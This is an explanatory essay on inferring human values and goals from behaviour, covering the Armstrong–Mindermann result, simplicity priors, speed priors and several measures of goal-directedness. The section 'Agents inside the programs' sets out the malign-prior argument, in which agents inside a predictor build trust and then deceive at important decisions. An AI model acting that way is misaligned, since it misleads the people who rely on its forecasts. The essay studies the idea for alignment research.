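Armstrong and Mindermann mention an extreme language that encodes the intended pair as the single digit 0 and gives every other pair a very long code. In this language, the degenerate pairs are no longer simpler than the intended one. But someone could just as easily assign 0 to the twin with the opposite values.

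The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised a similar problem with the invented word "grue". A thing is grue if someone first examines it before a certain date and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Until that date, every emerald anyone has examined is both green and grue, and "all emeralds are grue" is no longer than "all emeralds are green". We need a date to define "grue", but people who had grown up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" would need one to define "green". Examining a new emerald after the date would show which claim is true, whereas no later observation will ever distinguish Leo's intended pair from its twin.

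### Agents that never test their prior

The choice of language can cause more harm when an agent acts on its prior than when it only predicts. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) studies AIXI, an idealised agent that gives more weight to computable environments with shorter descriptions and takes the actions with the highest expected reward. In predicting a deterministic sequence, a change of language changes the number of errors by at most a constant, but Leike and Hutter show that AIXI has no comparable guarantee.

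A "dogmatic prior" can keep an agent to almost any policy. It puts most of its weight on an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy, but never gives reward again once the agent departs from it. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, this environment has 99% of the weight, and an ordinary mixture of environments has the other 1%. Departing from the policy is then worth at most 0.01, so the agent won't do it as long as it expects more than that from following the policy. While it follows the policy, both predict the same experiences, so the weights never change.

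In a task that gives 1 point for each correctly predicted bit, an agent with a dogmatic prior could stay with a policy that gets a third of the bits right, although tossing a coin would get half right. An assistant with such a prior might leave Nora on the sofa indefinitely because it expected disaster if it ever suggested a walk.

Leike and Hutter note that extra exploration can reduce the problem, though it may require actions that the agent expects to be very harmful or dangerous. Exploration helps because the environments differ in what happens when the agent departs from the policy. It wouldn't help an assistant choose between Leo's intended pair and its twin, because Leo would respond the same way under both, whatever the assistant tried.

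Requiring short translations to and from a standard language would not exclude every bad language. The dogmatic language in the example above needs only 7 extra bits to run programs from the standard language, and the translation in the other direction can also be short if the policy is simple, such as always doing nothing. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) lists another bad prior whose language needs no extra bits to run standard programs. Leike and Hutter also point out that this requirement only moves the problem to the choice of the standard language.

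### The search for a natural language

In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller tried to avoid choosing a standard description language by comparing how easily machines can emulate one another. A machine serves as a language here because it determines what each program prints.

Müller's example starts with an ordinary machine and the results of a million coin tosses. The shortest program that prints the results will almost certainly be about a million bits long. A second machine prints them whenever its program is the single digit 0. If a program starts with 1, the second machine drops that digit and runs the rest as the first machine would. The string has a probability of about 2^(−1,000,000) on the first machine and more than one half on the second. The second machine can emulate the first with one extra bit, but a program that makes the first emulate the second must contain the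 whole string. Müller therefore hoped to identify unnatural machines by how hard they are to emulate.

Müller imagined a random process that moves from each machine to one that it emulates. If the process settled into a stable pattern, the proportion of time it spent at each machine would be a natural weight for that machine. He proved that no such pattern exists for the set of all universal machines. Some machines nearly always emulate a slightly modified copy of themselves, which does the same in turn, a behaviour he compares to a computer virus. The process can therefore drift away and never return.

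The process does settle down for some smaller sets of machines. However, if we rename the outputs of the machines in one of these sets, using any reversible rule that a program can carry out, we get another set that works equally well. Müller concludes that every attempt to remove the dependence on a machine will face this ambiguity.

One such rule replaces each planner–reward pair with its sign-reversed twin. On the renamed machines, the twin is as long as the intended pair was on the original machines. If the set already contains the renamed version of each of its machines, Müller's theorem gives the pair and its twin the same probability. Preferring one of them therefore requires a reason other than how easily machines emulate one another.

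### Short words for human concepts

A more practical suggestion is to use a language with short codes for concepts such as being tired, giving in or wanting to be fit. This seems legitimate for prediction. If these concepts have helped to predict the behaviour of thousands of other people, giving them short codes uses that evidence. The observer has to fix the codes before looking at Nora's record, but if they suit her badly, enough observations of her choices can eventually outweigh them.

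The same words contain judgements that her choices can't test. "Gave in" describes what Nora did and also implies that it was a mistake. Translating the phrase into a language without such concepts would require a rule for deciding which evenings count as giving in. That rule is information about how people judge one another, and the observer would add it to the prior by including the phrase in the description language.

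The answer also depends on whose vocabulary the observer uses. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study by Joan Miller, who found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. The shortest account of Nora could therefore differ between a language based on American explanations and one based on Indian explanations.

A convenient vocabulary gives only limited help, because it shortens the degenerate pairs too. Suppose new words reduce the intended pair from 1,200 bits to 700. If the new language is still c-reasonable with c = 30, the zero-reward pair now takes at most 730 bits. The intended pair can therefore be at most 30 bits shorter than each degenerate pair, however many words for human concepts the language contains.

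To favour the non-degenerate pair by a larger margin, the language would have to give the conversions themselves long descriptions, as the language with the one-digit code does. That amounts to a rule against degenerate pairs, so it would be clearer to state the rule openly and defend it.

### Lengths that nobody can compute

Even in a fixed language, no program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every string. Suppose a program of 10,000 bits could do so. A slightly longer program could use it to go through all strings in order and print the first one with a complexity above a million bits. But this longer program would be a description of that string in far fewer than a million bits, which contradicts the string's complexity being above a million.

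An observer can still find upper limits on complexity. If they find a 900-bit program for Leo's policy, the policy's complexity is at most 900 bits. Showing that no shorter program exists is much harder, because some shorter programs may still be running and the observer can't always tell whether they will ever stop. This is a problem because the intended pair and its rivals may differ by only a few bits.

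Statisticians usually avoid the problem by choosing a limited class of models and a simple code for their parameters. The lengths are then easy to compute, but anything outside the class in effect has infinite length. If Nora's observer considers only planners that look ahead some number of evenings, the choice of class, rather than the preference for short descriptions, rules out the zero-reward pair, however short it is.

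Neural networks can provide code lengths for much richer behaviour. The observer trains a network on the record as it arrives, noting the probability the network gives each choice before training on that choice. The sum of −log₂ of these probabilities is the record's code length in bits. This is a valid code length because someone with the same untrained network and training procedure could decode the record.

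Suppose a very simple learner has seen n evenings, t of them spent watching television, and gives television a probability of (t + 1)/(n + 2) for the next evening. It would encode thirty consecutive evenings of television in log₂ 31 bits, or about 5, without anyone writing down a hypothesis.

The network's design and training take the place of the description language. But this gives only the length of the behaviour and does not divide it into a planner and a reward. An observer could train a separate network for each, but the planner network might learn to ignore the reward network's output, which would produce a version of the zero-reward pair.

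### Charging for running time

Another substitute for program length also counts how long a program runs. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a "speed prior" of this kind in 2002. It seems well suited to explaining people, since a brain can carry out only so many steps before it has to act. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann consider two measures of a program with length l and running time t:

Kt = l + log t

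KT = l + t

A 1,000-bit program that runs for a million steps scores about 1,020 on Kt, which adds the base-2 logarithm of the running time to the program's length, and 1,001,000 on the measure that adds the running time itself. Unlike Kolmogorov complexity, Kt is computable in principle. An observer can find out whether any program scores at most B by running each program of length l for 2^(B − l) steps. By Kraft's inequality, this takes at most 2ᴮ steps in total, which is still infeasible if B is 1,000.

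In Proposition 10, Armstrong and Mindermann state that the zero-reward pair remains among the simplest under both measures. Its planner does not use the reward, so running the pair takes about as long as running the policy alone.

The greedy pair is slower because its planner checks the reward for each available action, and each check runs the policy again to see whether it would choose that action. With 1,000 actions, the policy runs 1,000 times. This adds about 10 bits to Kt but multiplies the running-time term in KT by 1,000.

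To avoid this, Armstrong and Mindermann also assume that a planner can read the source code of the program that computes the reward. They modify the greedy planner to check first whether this code gives 1 for doing what the policy does and 0 otherwise. If so, the planner runs the policy once and returns the result. For any other reward, it compares the actions as before. The modified planner always makes the same choices as the original, and it needs only a little more code and time than the policy alone. The same method works for the anti-greedy pair.

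The proof is only a sketch, and one could object that a planner should respond to a reward's value, however the reward is written. But the speed prior would still fail without the assumption, because the result for the zero-reward pair doesn't depend on it. For Leo, who has only two actions, the greedy pair's Kt complexity would be just one bit higher even without the assumption.

Penalising running time could even put the intended pair at a disadvantage, because planning takes time. Suppose the chess program discussed earlier needs 27,000 steps to choose a move by looking ahead. Under KT, a program that produced the same moves using fast rules of thumb could be almost 27,000 bits longer and still score better. The best-scoring account of the chess program might then contain no goal.

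### Agents inside the programs

In a 2016 blog post, Christiano described a stranger way in which ignoring running time might lead an observer astray. It concerns the universal prior, also called the Solomonoff prior, which predicts by combining all programs that fit the record, weighted by length. He argued that some of these programs could contain agents who manipulate the predictions. Xu sets out the argument roughly as follows:

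1. The shortest program for a task may take a roundabout route. Xu imagines a version of Python in which programmers must type every character ten times, except inside quoted text. The shortest way to write almost any program is then to put ordinary Python in quotes and run it.
2. A program that simulates a whole universe can be very short. Xu estimates that the Game of Life, a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life and a rule for reading out predictions might take 16 bytes together, and gives a range of 10 to 1,000 bytes for such universes.
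3. Evolution would produce agents with goals in some of these universes.
4. If the agents found that their physics was simple, they could infer that their universe had some weight in the prior, and that people elsewhere might base decisions on it.
5. They could work out which parts of their universe a short program would be likely to read, and take control of those parts.
6. They would predict accurately at first to gain weight, then give false predictions when an important decision depended on them.

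These programs compete with honest ones, such as a program that simulates our universe and locates the person whose behaviour the observer wants to predict. Locating one person takes many bits, but the agents can save some of them by concentrating on important decisions and on people whose version of the prior favours the agents' universe. Xu guesses that this raises these programs' weight by a factor of between a billion and a trillion, or 30 to 40 bits.

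*Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* objects that agents in a computable universe could influence the universal prior but not understand how people used it, because the prior is not computable and so they could never simulate anyone using it. They could simulate and understand people who use a practical approximation, but they could not influence that approximation if, as is likely, it favoured fast programs, because a program that has to simulate entire galaxies is slow.

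A commenter replies that rough knowledge may be enough. For example, one of ten experts advising a government can guess how to win its trust without simulating it. This reasonably answers the point about simulation, but it doesn't show that a practical method would give slow programs much weight.

The agents might also be unable to control what the program prints. A simple program might start reading a cell at the first moment of its universe, long before life appeared. Christiano answers that honest programs have a similar problem, since they must start reading at a particular place and time in our universe. The agents can't observe which cell the program reads either, though Xu suggests they could send the same message through many places at once.

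A program that turns deceptive need not be longer than one that stays honest, contrary to another objection. Deception would add bits if it were part of the code, but here the agents decide to deceive, so it adds none. The influence of agents with opposing goals might cancel out, but Xu thinks a single simple universe could have most of the influence on any particular decision.

Cole Wyeth used to doubt the argument for a different reason, which he describes in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025). He thought that if sound reasoning implies we may be living in a simulation whose creators will interfere, we should take that possibility seriously too, and the prior is not wrong. He has since partly changed his mind. A commenter on his post suggests that the problem may be more about decisions than beliefs, since we could refuse to do what the simulators want.

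None of this matters for a policy as small as Leo's. It could matter only for a record so long that simulating a universe was one of the shortest ways to produce it. Even then, false forecasts would lengthen the description. A program that gave a probability of one in a thousand to what Nora actually did would need about 10 more bits to encode it than a program that gave it a probability of one.

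The agents could predict every evening of Nora's life correctly and still output whatever reward suited them, with a planner that makes it fit her behaviour. No later evening would reveal that their account of her values was false. The degenerate pairs can already mislead an observer without any agents, but here the agents would have chosen the error for a purpose.

A penalty on running time might rule out these programs. Under Kt, simulating a universe for 2³⁰⁰ steps adds 300 bits. That would outweigh a 40-bit advantage over a fast honest program, but not over an honest program that also had to simulate a universe. KT would rule out any program that slow. The zero-reward pair would remain among the simplest under either measure.

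## Counting a goal as real only if it compresses behaviour

Leo's greedy reward gives him a point for whatever he does, so stating it takes about as many bits as stating his behaviour. But the goal "win at chess" is far shorter than a list of a good player's moves. Several researchers have therefore proposed attributing a goal to someone only if it takes far fewer bits to state than the behaviour it explains.

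### Patterns and the intentional stance

We can predict that a man will duck if someone throws a brick at him, without tracing the light from the brick to his eyes and the signals along his nerves. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls this taking the intentional stance, which means predicting something by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. His paper *Real Patterns* (1991) uses description length to explain when the pattern behind such predictions is real.

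Dennett's simplest example is a picture made of 900 black or white dots, which form five black bars. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. Describing the bars and then listing the exceptions is usually shorter. If a quarter of the dots are wrong, an efficient list of exceptions takes about 730 bits, and if half are wrong, describing the bars saves nothing. For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone can find that description.

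He applies the same idea to a chess-playing computer built inside the Game of Life from about ten trillion cells. An observer could predict its next move by updating every cell through a few hundred thousand generations. Someone who realised that the cells were playing chess could just work out the best move, though this prediction could be wrong because the program might play badly.

Two people can find different patterns in the same behaviour. In Dennett's example, Brown and Jones have rival accounts of Ella's beliefs and desires. Both accounts predict her actions well in the long run, but Brown and Jones treat different actions as noise. Dennett argues that there may be no deeper fact that makes one account right. He also mentions two people who predict exactly the same behaviour from a machine but disagree about which of its outputs are errors. An observer choosing between the television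 and weak-will accounts of Nora is in the same position.

### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn the intentional stance into a calculation by comparing two kinds of description of a system. A device description gives the system's response to each input, while an agent description gives a goal and predicts that the system will usually take the best action for reaching it. Each kind starts with a probability of one half, and Bayes's rule updates the odds as the system acts.

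In the paper's experiments, a triangle moves around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons, which are the possible goals. A device chooses its next move from its last move and whatever is in front of it, which allows about 10¹⁴ rules. The table shows how many bits each kind of description needs to encode the triangle's moves, converted from the paper's natural logarithms.

| Behaviour | Device | Agent |
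|---|---|---|
| Running in circles | 26 | 54 |
| Turning at each wall | 29 | 66 |
| Going straight to a balloon | 26 | 16 |
| Taking 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away | 121 | 104 |
| Moving at random for 100 steps | 204 | 208 |

The triangle that took 66 steps still looks like an agent, because a device would have been unlikely to reach that balloon at all. An agent description can therefore allow for many mistakes and still be better than a device description.

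The result also depends on which agents the observer considers. In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. If agents can have only one goal, the agent description needs 133 bits and the device description 93, so the triangle looks like a device. If agents can switch goals, the agent description needs only 44 bits. Similarly, one might say that the triangle that turns at walls wants to avoid them, but the observer's list of possible goals did not include this one.

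### Kosoy's measure

The AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy proposed a measure that compares the length of a goal with the length of the policies that achieve it equally well. A policy π has goal-directed intelligence of at least g if there are a utility function U and a prior ζ for which every policy π′ that does at least as well as π satisfies

K(π′) ≥ D(ζ₀ ‖ ζ) + K(U) + g

The symbols have the following meanings:

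- U is the goal. It gives a value to each possible history of actions and observations.
- ζ represents beliefs about the environment. A policy does at least as well as π if its expected value of U under these beliefs is at least as high.
- K(π′) and K(U) are the description lengths of the rival policy and the goal.
- ζ₀ is the Solomonoff prior, and D(ζ₀ ‖ ζ) is a form of Kullback–Leibler divergence. It adds a charge for beliefs that give too little weight to possibilities that ζ₀ includes.
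- g is the number of bits left over.

Suppose the goal takes 300 bits, the beliefs add 100 bits, and the shortest policy that does as well as π takes 900 bits. Then g is 500. The definition uses the length of that shortest policy rather than the length of π itself, so adding pointless complications to a policy doesn't raise its score.

We can check this against the greedy reward U for π. A program for U becomes a program for π if we add instructions to try each action and choose the rewarded one. If these instructions take e bits, K(π) is at most K(U) + e. The definition also requires K(π) to be at least D(ζ₀ ‖ ζ) + K(U) + g, because π does as well as itself. Both bounds can hold only if g is at most e.

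If the reward is zero everywhere, every policy does equally well, including the shortest one, which might be to always take the first action. If that policy takes 10 bits to describe, g can't be above 10. Changing the description language changes g only by a constant, so a large g is still meaningful even though differences of a few bits aren't.

Kosoy initially thought that program length alone couldn't work. "The best policy for this goal and these beliefs" is itself a short description of a policy, so if a program can compute that policy, g can never be large. For example, a short program can play perfect chess by exhaustive search. Her first solution was to count the computing resources a program uses as well as its length. If running time is weighted as it is in Kt, searching 10⁴⁰ positions adds about 133 bits, so a strong, fast player can have a positive g. She later noted that length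 alone can work, because the Solomonoff prior is not computable, and an agent with sufficiently broad beliefs may therefore do better than any short program.

### Maximum-entropy goal-directedness

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) instead measure how much better a goal predicts behaviour than random guessing does. For each achievable level of success at the goal, they take the most random policy that reaches it. This gives a family of noisy planners, from perfect to completely random. The score is the average log-probability that the best-fitting planner gives to the actual choices, minus their log-probability under random choice.

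MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a mouse with cheese either to its left or to its right. The mouse moves towards the cheese 80% of the time, and so does the best-fitting planner. Encoding each choice takes an average of 0.72 bits with this planner and 1 bit with random guessing, so the score is 0.28 bits, or 0.19 in the natural units they use. A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 1 bit.

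A reward of zero scores 0, because it allows only the random planner. The greedy reward is more of a problem, because the measure doesn't penalise a goal for its length. Any deterministic policy gets the highest possible score for the goal of doing exactly what it does. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by letting the observer define goals over outcomes alone, such as whether the mouse gets the cheese. They mention penalising complex goals as an alternative.

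For Leo, leaving out actions would remove the greedy reward, but it would also remove the point he gets for watching television, which is part of his intended reward. If the observer counts having watched television as an outcome, the greedy reward becomes possible again.

In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) measure goal-directedness without choosing a particular goal. They compare how likely a policy is to arise from optimising a randomly chosen reward, or one that is zero almost everywhere, with how likely it is to arise from a less goal-directed method, such as picking a policy at random. The ratio of these probabilities can be evidence that Leo has some goal, but an assistant would still not know which one.

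### Goals in reverse

A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 1 bit for the goal of getting it. MacDermott and colleagues prove that multiplying a goal by any nonzero number, including a negative one, leaves its score unchanged. Leo's intended reward and its negative therefore always get the same score.

In the method of Orseau and colleagues, an agent's error rate can be anything from 0 to 1, so the candidates include agents that nearly always choose wrongly. With only two actions, a goal and its opposite again tie. Nora's record of thirty evenings of television has a probability of 1 in 31 whether her goal is to watch television or to exercise. With four actions, as on the grid, an agent that always avoids the best action could still take any of the other three, so the reversed goal predicts less well.

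MacDermott and colleagues suggest making the score negative when a policy does worse than random choice. Kosoy's measure already distinguishes pursuing U from pursuing −U. If a policy does very well on U, it does very badly on −U, so some short policy will do at least as well on −U, and g for −U will be small.

| Measure | Zero reward | Greedy reward | Reversed goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orseau and colleagues | No better than chance | About as long as the behaviour | Ties if there are two actions |
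| Kosoy | g of a few bits at most | g of a few bits at most | Small g if the person does very well on the original goal |
| Maximum entropy | Score of 0 | Excluded if goals can't depend on actions | Ties |
| Maximum entropy with a sign | Score of 0 | Excluded if goals can't depend on actions | Negative if the person beats chance on the original goal |

All these measures exclude the zero-reward pair by requiring the goal itself to account for the behaviour. This requirement is an assumption about planners as well as a preference for short descriptions.

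Correcting the sign also requires assuming that people are better than chance at getting what they want. Leo does better than chance only if he starts fit. Under his intended reward, his policy is then worth 20, compared with 16 for tossing a coin each evening. If he starts unfit, his policy is worth 10 and the coin 14. A version of the signed measure with discounting would therefore attribute the intended reward to him when he starts fit and the opposite reward when he starts unfit. If he is equally likely to start in either state, his policy and the coin both average 15, so his score is 0.

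### A thermostat and a chess table

Dennett describes the thermostat as the simplest artefact to which we can usefully apply the intentional stance. Orseau and colleagues explain that the rule "heat when the room is too cold" and the goal "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple, so neither description has a clear advantage. Kosoy's measure gives a similar result, because the shortest policy that achieves the goal as well as the thermostat does is the thermostat's own rule, which is about as short as the goal.

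The maximum-entropy measure gives a very different result, because a system that reliably succeeds scores well even if its behaviour is very simple. If the room is equally likely to be too warm or too cold, a working thermostat scores 1 bit per decision, the same as a mouse that always finds the cheese.

*Discovering Agents*, by Kenton and colleagues, instead defines an agent causally, as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions had different effects. An existing thermostat is not an agent by this definition, because it would carry on as before if someone altered the heater so that it cooled the room. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent.

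A table that lists a strong chess program's move for every position would play exactly like the program without doing any planning. Measures based on behaviour must give the two the same score, because K depends on the shortest program for the policy, not on how the player was built. Orseau and colleagues accept a similar result for the policy network of the go program AlphaGo, which can play well without searching ahead. Its weights look like a long list of arbitrary numbers, but the goal of winning at go is easy to state.

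This is reasonable for predicting the next move, but a high score is therefore not evidence of a goal inside the player. In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022), Biehl and Virgo propose examining a system's internal states too, by checking whether they can be interpreted as beliefs and whether the system's actions are optimal given those beliefs and a goal. Even this test might not exclude the table, since a marker showing the current position could count as a belief about it. The test would exclude many real people, because it requires optimal actions.

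### Whether goals can be measured objectively

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. One of their objections is that a goal can always be described more specifically. The mouse might want an end to its hunger, any cheese, or this piece of cheese. Another is that the calculations soon become intractable when agents respond to one another. If two mice compete for the cheese, each one's best move depends on what the other will do. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score shows how well a model fits a system, not a property of the system itself.

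Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*. A broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20 degrees could have the goal of doing so, and a rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. To dismiss these goals as meaningless, we need some principle that the behaviour doesn't supply. They treat this principle as part of a reference frame, along with choices such as where the agent ends and its environment begins.

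Defenders can accept much of this. Once two observers agree on the possible goals, the outcomes and the description language, they should get the same score for the same policy. Abel and colleagues suggest that predictive or explanatory power could help choose the frame. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves accept that the measures may be useful heuristics if researchers state their assumptions and use the measures in suitable settings.

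Some of the objections are also weaker than they first appear. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that a mouse that wants cheese has no reason to prefer any path through a grid without cheese, so it may as well wander at random, which gives a maximum-entropy score of 0. They argue that 0 is the highest score any mouse could get there, so it doesn't show that this one has no interest in cheese. But MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as evidence of goal-directedness, and say that a lack of evidence need not mean a lack of goal-directedness.

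The objection about how finely to describe a goal is harder to answer when the aim is to help someone. A forecaster can treat "wants cheese" and "wants an end to hunger" as the same goal until they predict different choices, but an assistant deciding whether to offer bread has to distinguish them, because bread would satisfy only the second.

### The most compressive goal

Requiring a goal to compress behaviour excludes the zero and greedy rewards, but many other goals can compress the same behaviour. The goal that compresses it best may not be what the person values.

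MacDermott and colleagues show this in an experiment with a known reward. An agent crossed a grid to reach a goal region while avoiding a cliff, and they enlarged the region from one square to as many as four in each direction. As the task became easier, the agent's score for its true reward fell. Its score for the best-fitting goal stayed higher because the agent always went to the nearest goal squares. A goal containing only those squares explained its behaviour better than the true reward did, even though the other squares gave the same reward.

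A person with strong biases poses the opposite problem, because she may do badly on the goal she actually has. Suppose her wish to be healthy takes 300 bits to state, and a 350-bit policy would achieve it as well as she does. Then g is at most 50 for that goal. A goal that treats all her biases as things she enjoys might take 500 bits. If no policy shorter than 9,000 bits did as well on it, g could be as high as 8,500, ignoring any penalty for beliefs. Kosoy's measure would then be higher for the goal under which she makes hardly any mistakes.

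Nora's behaviour is too simple to give a high g for any goal, but the same tendency applies. If b is 2, always exercising is better than always watching television and takes about as many bits to state. Her failure to exercise therefore counts against the claim that she wants to be fit, even if the weak-will account is true.

A later version of Kosoy's proposal, described in *PreDCA*, gives each possible goal a weight proportional to

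2^(−K(U)) / (probability that a random policy does at least as well on U)

A goal gains weight if it is short and if few random policies would do as well on it as the person does. The weight therefore depends on how we draw the random policies. Suppose a person's brain takes a million bits to describe and makes ten million yes-or-no choices. If we choose each action by tossing a coin, the chance of matching every choice is 1 in 2^(10,000,000). The goal of acting exactly like that brain then has a weight of about 2^(9,000,000), despite its length. If we instead draw short policies more often, the chance of drawing this policy is at least about 1 in 2^(1,000,000), so the goal's weight is at most about 1.

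Requiring a goal to compress behaviour fixes the problem with the greedy reward but doesn't identify what people value. In the discussion of *PreDCA*, one commenter compares happiness as measured by certain brain chemicals with the happiness people would want if they were much wiser. Someone's present behaviour might serve both about equally well, but the chemical goal is probably easier to state. If it were 100 bits shorter, it would have about 10³⁰ times the weight, and an assistant might conclude that people would like to live as brains in vats.

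Even perfect behaviour wouldn't determine the goal. Kosoy conjectured that a sufficiently intelligent policy would determine its utility function well enough for an observer to find the best policy for that function. A reader of *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* asked whether one could alter the utility function in situations far from anything the agent does. The reply conceded that the conjecture was false as stated, because the agent's policy remains optimal if we set the utility to zero after any action it never takes.

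Suppose a woman never flies because the fares are too high. A goal that gives no value to anything that happens after she takes a flight would explain her behaviour equally well. An assistant that inferred this goal would have no reason to offer her a free ticket to visit her sister, even if it could get one.

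## Evidence and assumptions that rule out the degenerate candidates

An observer can ask the woman who never flies whether she would like a free ticket, but her answer is evidence about her goal only if the observer assumes that people usually mean what they say about such things. Under that assumption, a yes makes the goal that gives no value to anything after a flight look wrong. The assumption is needed because her answer is also behaviour, and an account on which she says yes out of politeness fits it just as well.

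Armstrong uses the term "normative assumption" for anything that favours some planner–reward pairs over others that fit the same policy. Examples include a prior over rewards, a belief that people are fully rational, and a rule for interpreting details about the person.

### How short an assumption can be

Armstrong argues that a normative assumption can be much shorter than the account of a person that it selects. His example is an agent whose program the observer can read. The assumption takes the form of a procedure that searches the program for three things:

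1. a component that takes a history of actions and observations and returns a number
2. a component that takes the first component and a history, and returns an action
3. a guarantee that the agent chooses its actions by running the second component on the first.

If the procedure finds all three, it returns the first component as the agent's reward. Otherwise it returns a reward of zero. By Rice's theorem, no procedure can check such a guarantee for every possible program, but this one would work for many. The procedure might be 500 bits long and still find a reward that is a million bits long, because those million bits come from the agent's program.

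The procedure assumes that the numbers a planner uses measure how much the agent wants each outcome. A program that picks the action with the lowest number would also pass all three tests, and the procedure would return its numbers as rewards even though the agent prefers them low. To rule this out, the observer would have to add a test of whether the planner tends to choose actions with high numbers.

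A human brain isn't divided so neatly, and Armstrong expects the procedure would return zero if applied to a brain. He is looking for a longer version that works for people. It could include a great deal about how people think, since its output for anything else wouldn't matter. He sees no reason for it to be as long as the account of values it produces.

Assumptions that only exclude bad answers achieve less. Armstrong says that two bits of information would rule out all three degenerate pairs, but others nearly as bad would take their place. One is the mixed pair for Leo, in which the planner always chooses television when he is unfit and acts greedily when he is fit. Excluding each further pair takes more information, and an observer who excluded them all would have specified the intended pair by hand.

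A short assumption therefore has to make some richer source of information usable. Proposed sources include speech, the brain, tasks with known goals, and answers to well-chosen questions.

### What people say about themselves

In the discussion of Kokotajlo's argument, one reader objected that Armstrong and Mindermann had left out the most useful evidence, which is people's own remarks that they would exercise if they were more rational, or that they do want something. These remarks are about the split between planner and reward, so an account of Nora that has to agree with them can't give her an empty reward. The reader accepted that the degenerate split might be the simplest for a mind drawn at random from all possible minds. But we know a lot about how human minds evolved, and we would know similar things about aliens from our own universe.

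Armstrong replied that a remark is an action, and that we need some rule to infer values from it. The planner in the zero-reward pair can generate the act of watching television and the remark "I should be exercising" equally well.

An observer who is 90% sure of the rule that Nora's remarks reflect her values leaves a 10% chance that she would make the same remarks whatever she valued. Under the weak-will account, her remarks are equally likely in both cases. Under the zero-reward account, she would make them only in the second case, so they are a tenth as probable. The weak-will account therefore gains 3.3 bits, however many remarks she makes. In the earlier example, Leo's degenerate pairs were ahead by at least 170 bits. To close a gap that large with speech alone, the observer would have to be almost perfectly certain of the rule before hearing anything.

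The rule also needs exceptions. Clara says she cares about the poor, and an observer who believed everyone would have to believe her.

Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*, considers whether a few labelled examples could supply the rule. Someone might tell a learning algorithm that a particular case of anchoring is a bias, that people are at least weakly rational, and that they often overlook options they have never seen. In his optimistic scenario, the algorithm infers from these examples what we mean by a preference and can then learn from psychology papers, encyclopaedias and novels, which it would otherwise treat as more behaviour to predict. Without the labels, he argues, one of the simplest explanations would be that people are always rational and that their writings are like a dishonest politician's speeches.

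In his pessimistic scenario, preferences and biases don't form two natural groups. Anchoring is formally very close to a taste for certain numbers, and has little in common with hindsight bias or racial bias. The algorithm would then sort the labelled cases correctly but make large errors on others. More labels would help only with cases similar to the new examples, and a more intelligent algorithm would do no better, because the categories would be unclear.

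Even a plain statement of preference can need a lot of interpretation. Armstrong quotes a remark attributed to Herodotus, that civil strife is as much worse than war as war is worse than peace. Before relying on it, a reader would want to know whether it is genuine, what Herodotus had lived through and how warfare has changed since. People answer such questions using their understanding of other minds, which the algorithm lacks.

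Language models can now explain anchoring and recognise it in a story, which gives some support to the optimistic scenario in familiar cases. It is weaker evidence about cases where people disagree.

In a comment on Armstrong's post, Sammy Martin suggests comparing what people do with what they approve of. If Nora's actions and approval reflect the same values, any difference between the two must come from bias. For example, people tend to discount the future more steeply in their choices than in their stated preferences. The comparison might reduce the number of labels the algorithm needs, but it doesn't show whether the bias is in the actions or the approval. Nora may approve of exercise because she values fitness, or because approving of it sounds respectable. Martin accepts that someone would still have to say what counts as a bias.

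### Evidence from the brain

Brain data could distinguish between mechanisms that produce the same behaviour. Suppose recordings showed that Nora's brain predicts the benefits of exercise each evening and that another process then overrides the prediction. This would fit the weak-will account better than the television account, under which there is nothing to override.

But the recordings aren't labelled, so the signal that looks like a wish to be fit might be a prediction of what her friends would think. The machine with buttons B(0) and B(1) raised the same problem, since the observer knew its whole algorithm and could still read three different goals into it. Another commenter, Steven Byrnes, asked whether a perfect model of the brain would help, and guessed that Armstrong would say it wouldn't without a function for reading beliefs, preferences and biases from it.

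People interpret one another fairly well, so the observer might look for the part of the brain that does this and copy it. Armstrong's pessimistic scenario applies here too. The brain often reuses its parts, as when moral judgements about purity draw on disgust, so the mechanism for understanding others may be mixed up with the rest of the brain. We might then need to understand other minds already in order to find it.

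### Tasks with known goals

If the observer knows what a person is trying to achieve in a task, the person's behaviour there gives direct information about their planner. In the earlier count, ten possible rewards and four policies allowed 1,048,576 planners. Seeing what Nora does under one known reward leaves a quarter of them, or 262,144, and seeing what she does under nine leaves four, which differ only in what she would do under the tenth.

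This can correct the mistake about her present bias. Suppose she plays a game in which she can take 1 point tonight or 2 points tomorrow, and each point is worth as much to her as a point of enjoyment. With an ordinary discount factor of 0.9 and no present bias, she would wait 69% of the time. If she also halves the value of all later rewards, she would wait 48% of the time. An observer who sees 48% can conclude that she has the bias. Her 48% rate of exercise then implies that being fit is worth 2 to her, rather than 1, and the observer will correctly advise her to exercise.

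The method assumes that she plans the same way in the game and at home. If she were patient about points but not about exercise, the observer would see 69% in the game, conclude that she had no present bias and wrongly advise her to watch television. The method also assumes that the observer is right about her goal in the game. If she took the early point to finish sooner, she would look more present-biased than she is.

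Observing her at home can't confirm that she uses the same planner there as in games. If planners could vary freely between tasks, watching her play a thousand games would leave her behaviour at home as ambiguous as before. The zero-reward pair would still fit that behaviour, with a planner that pursued points in games and ignored rewards at home.

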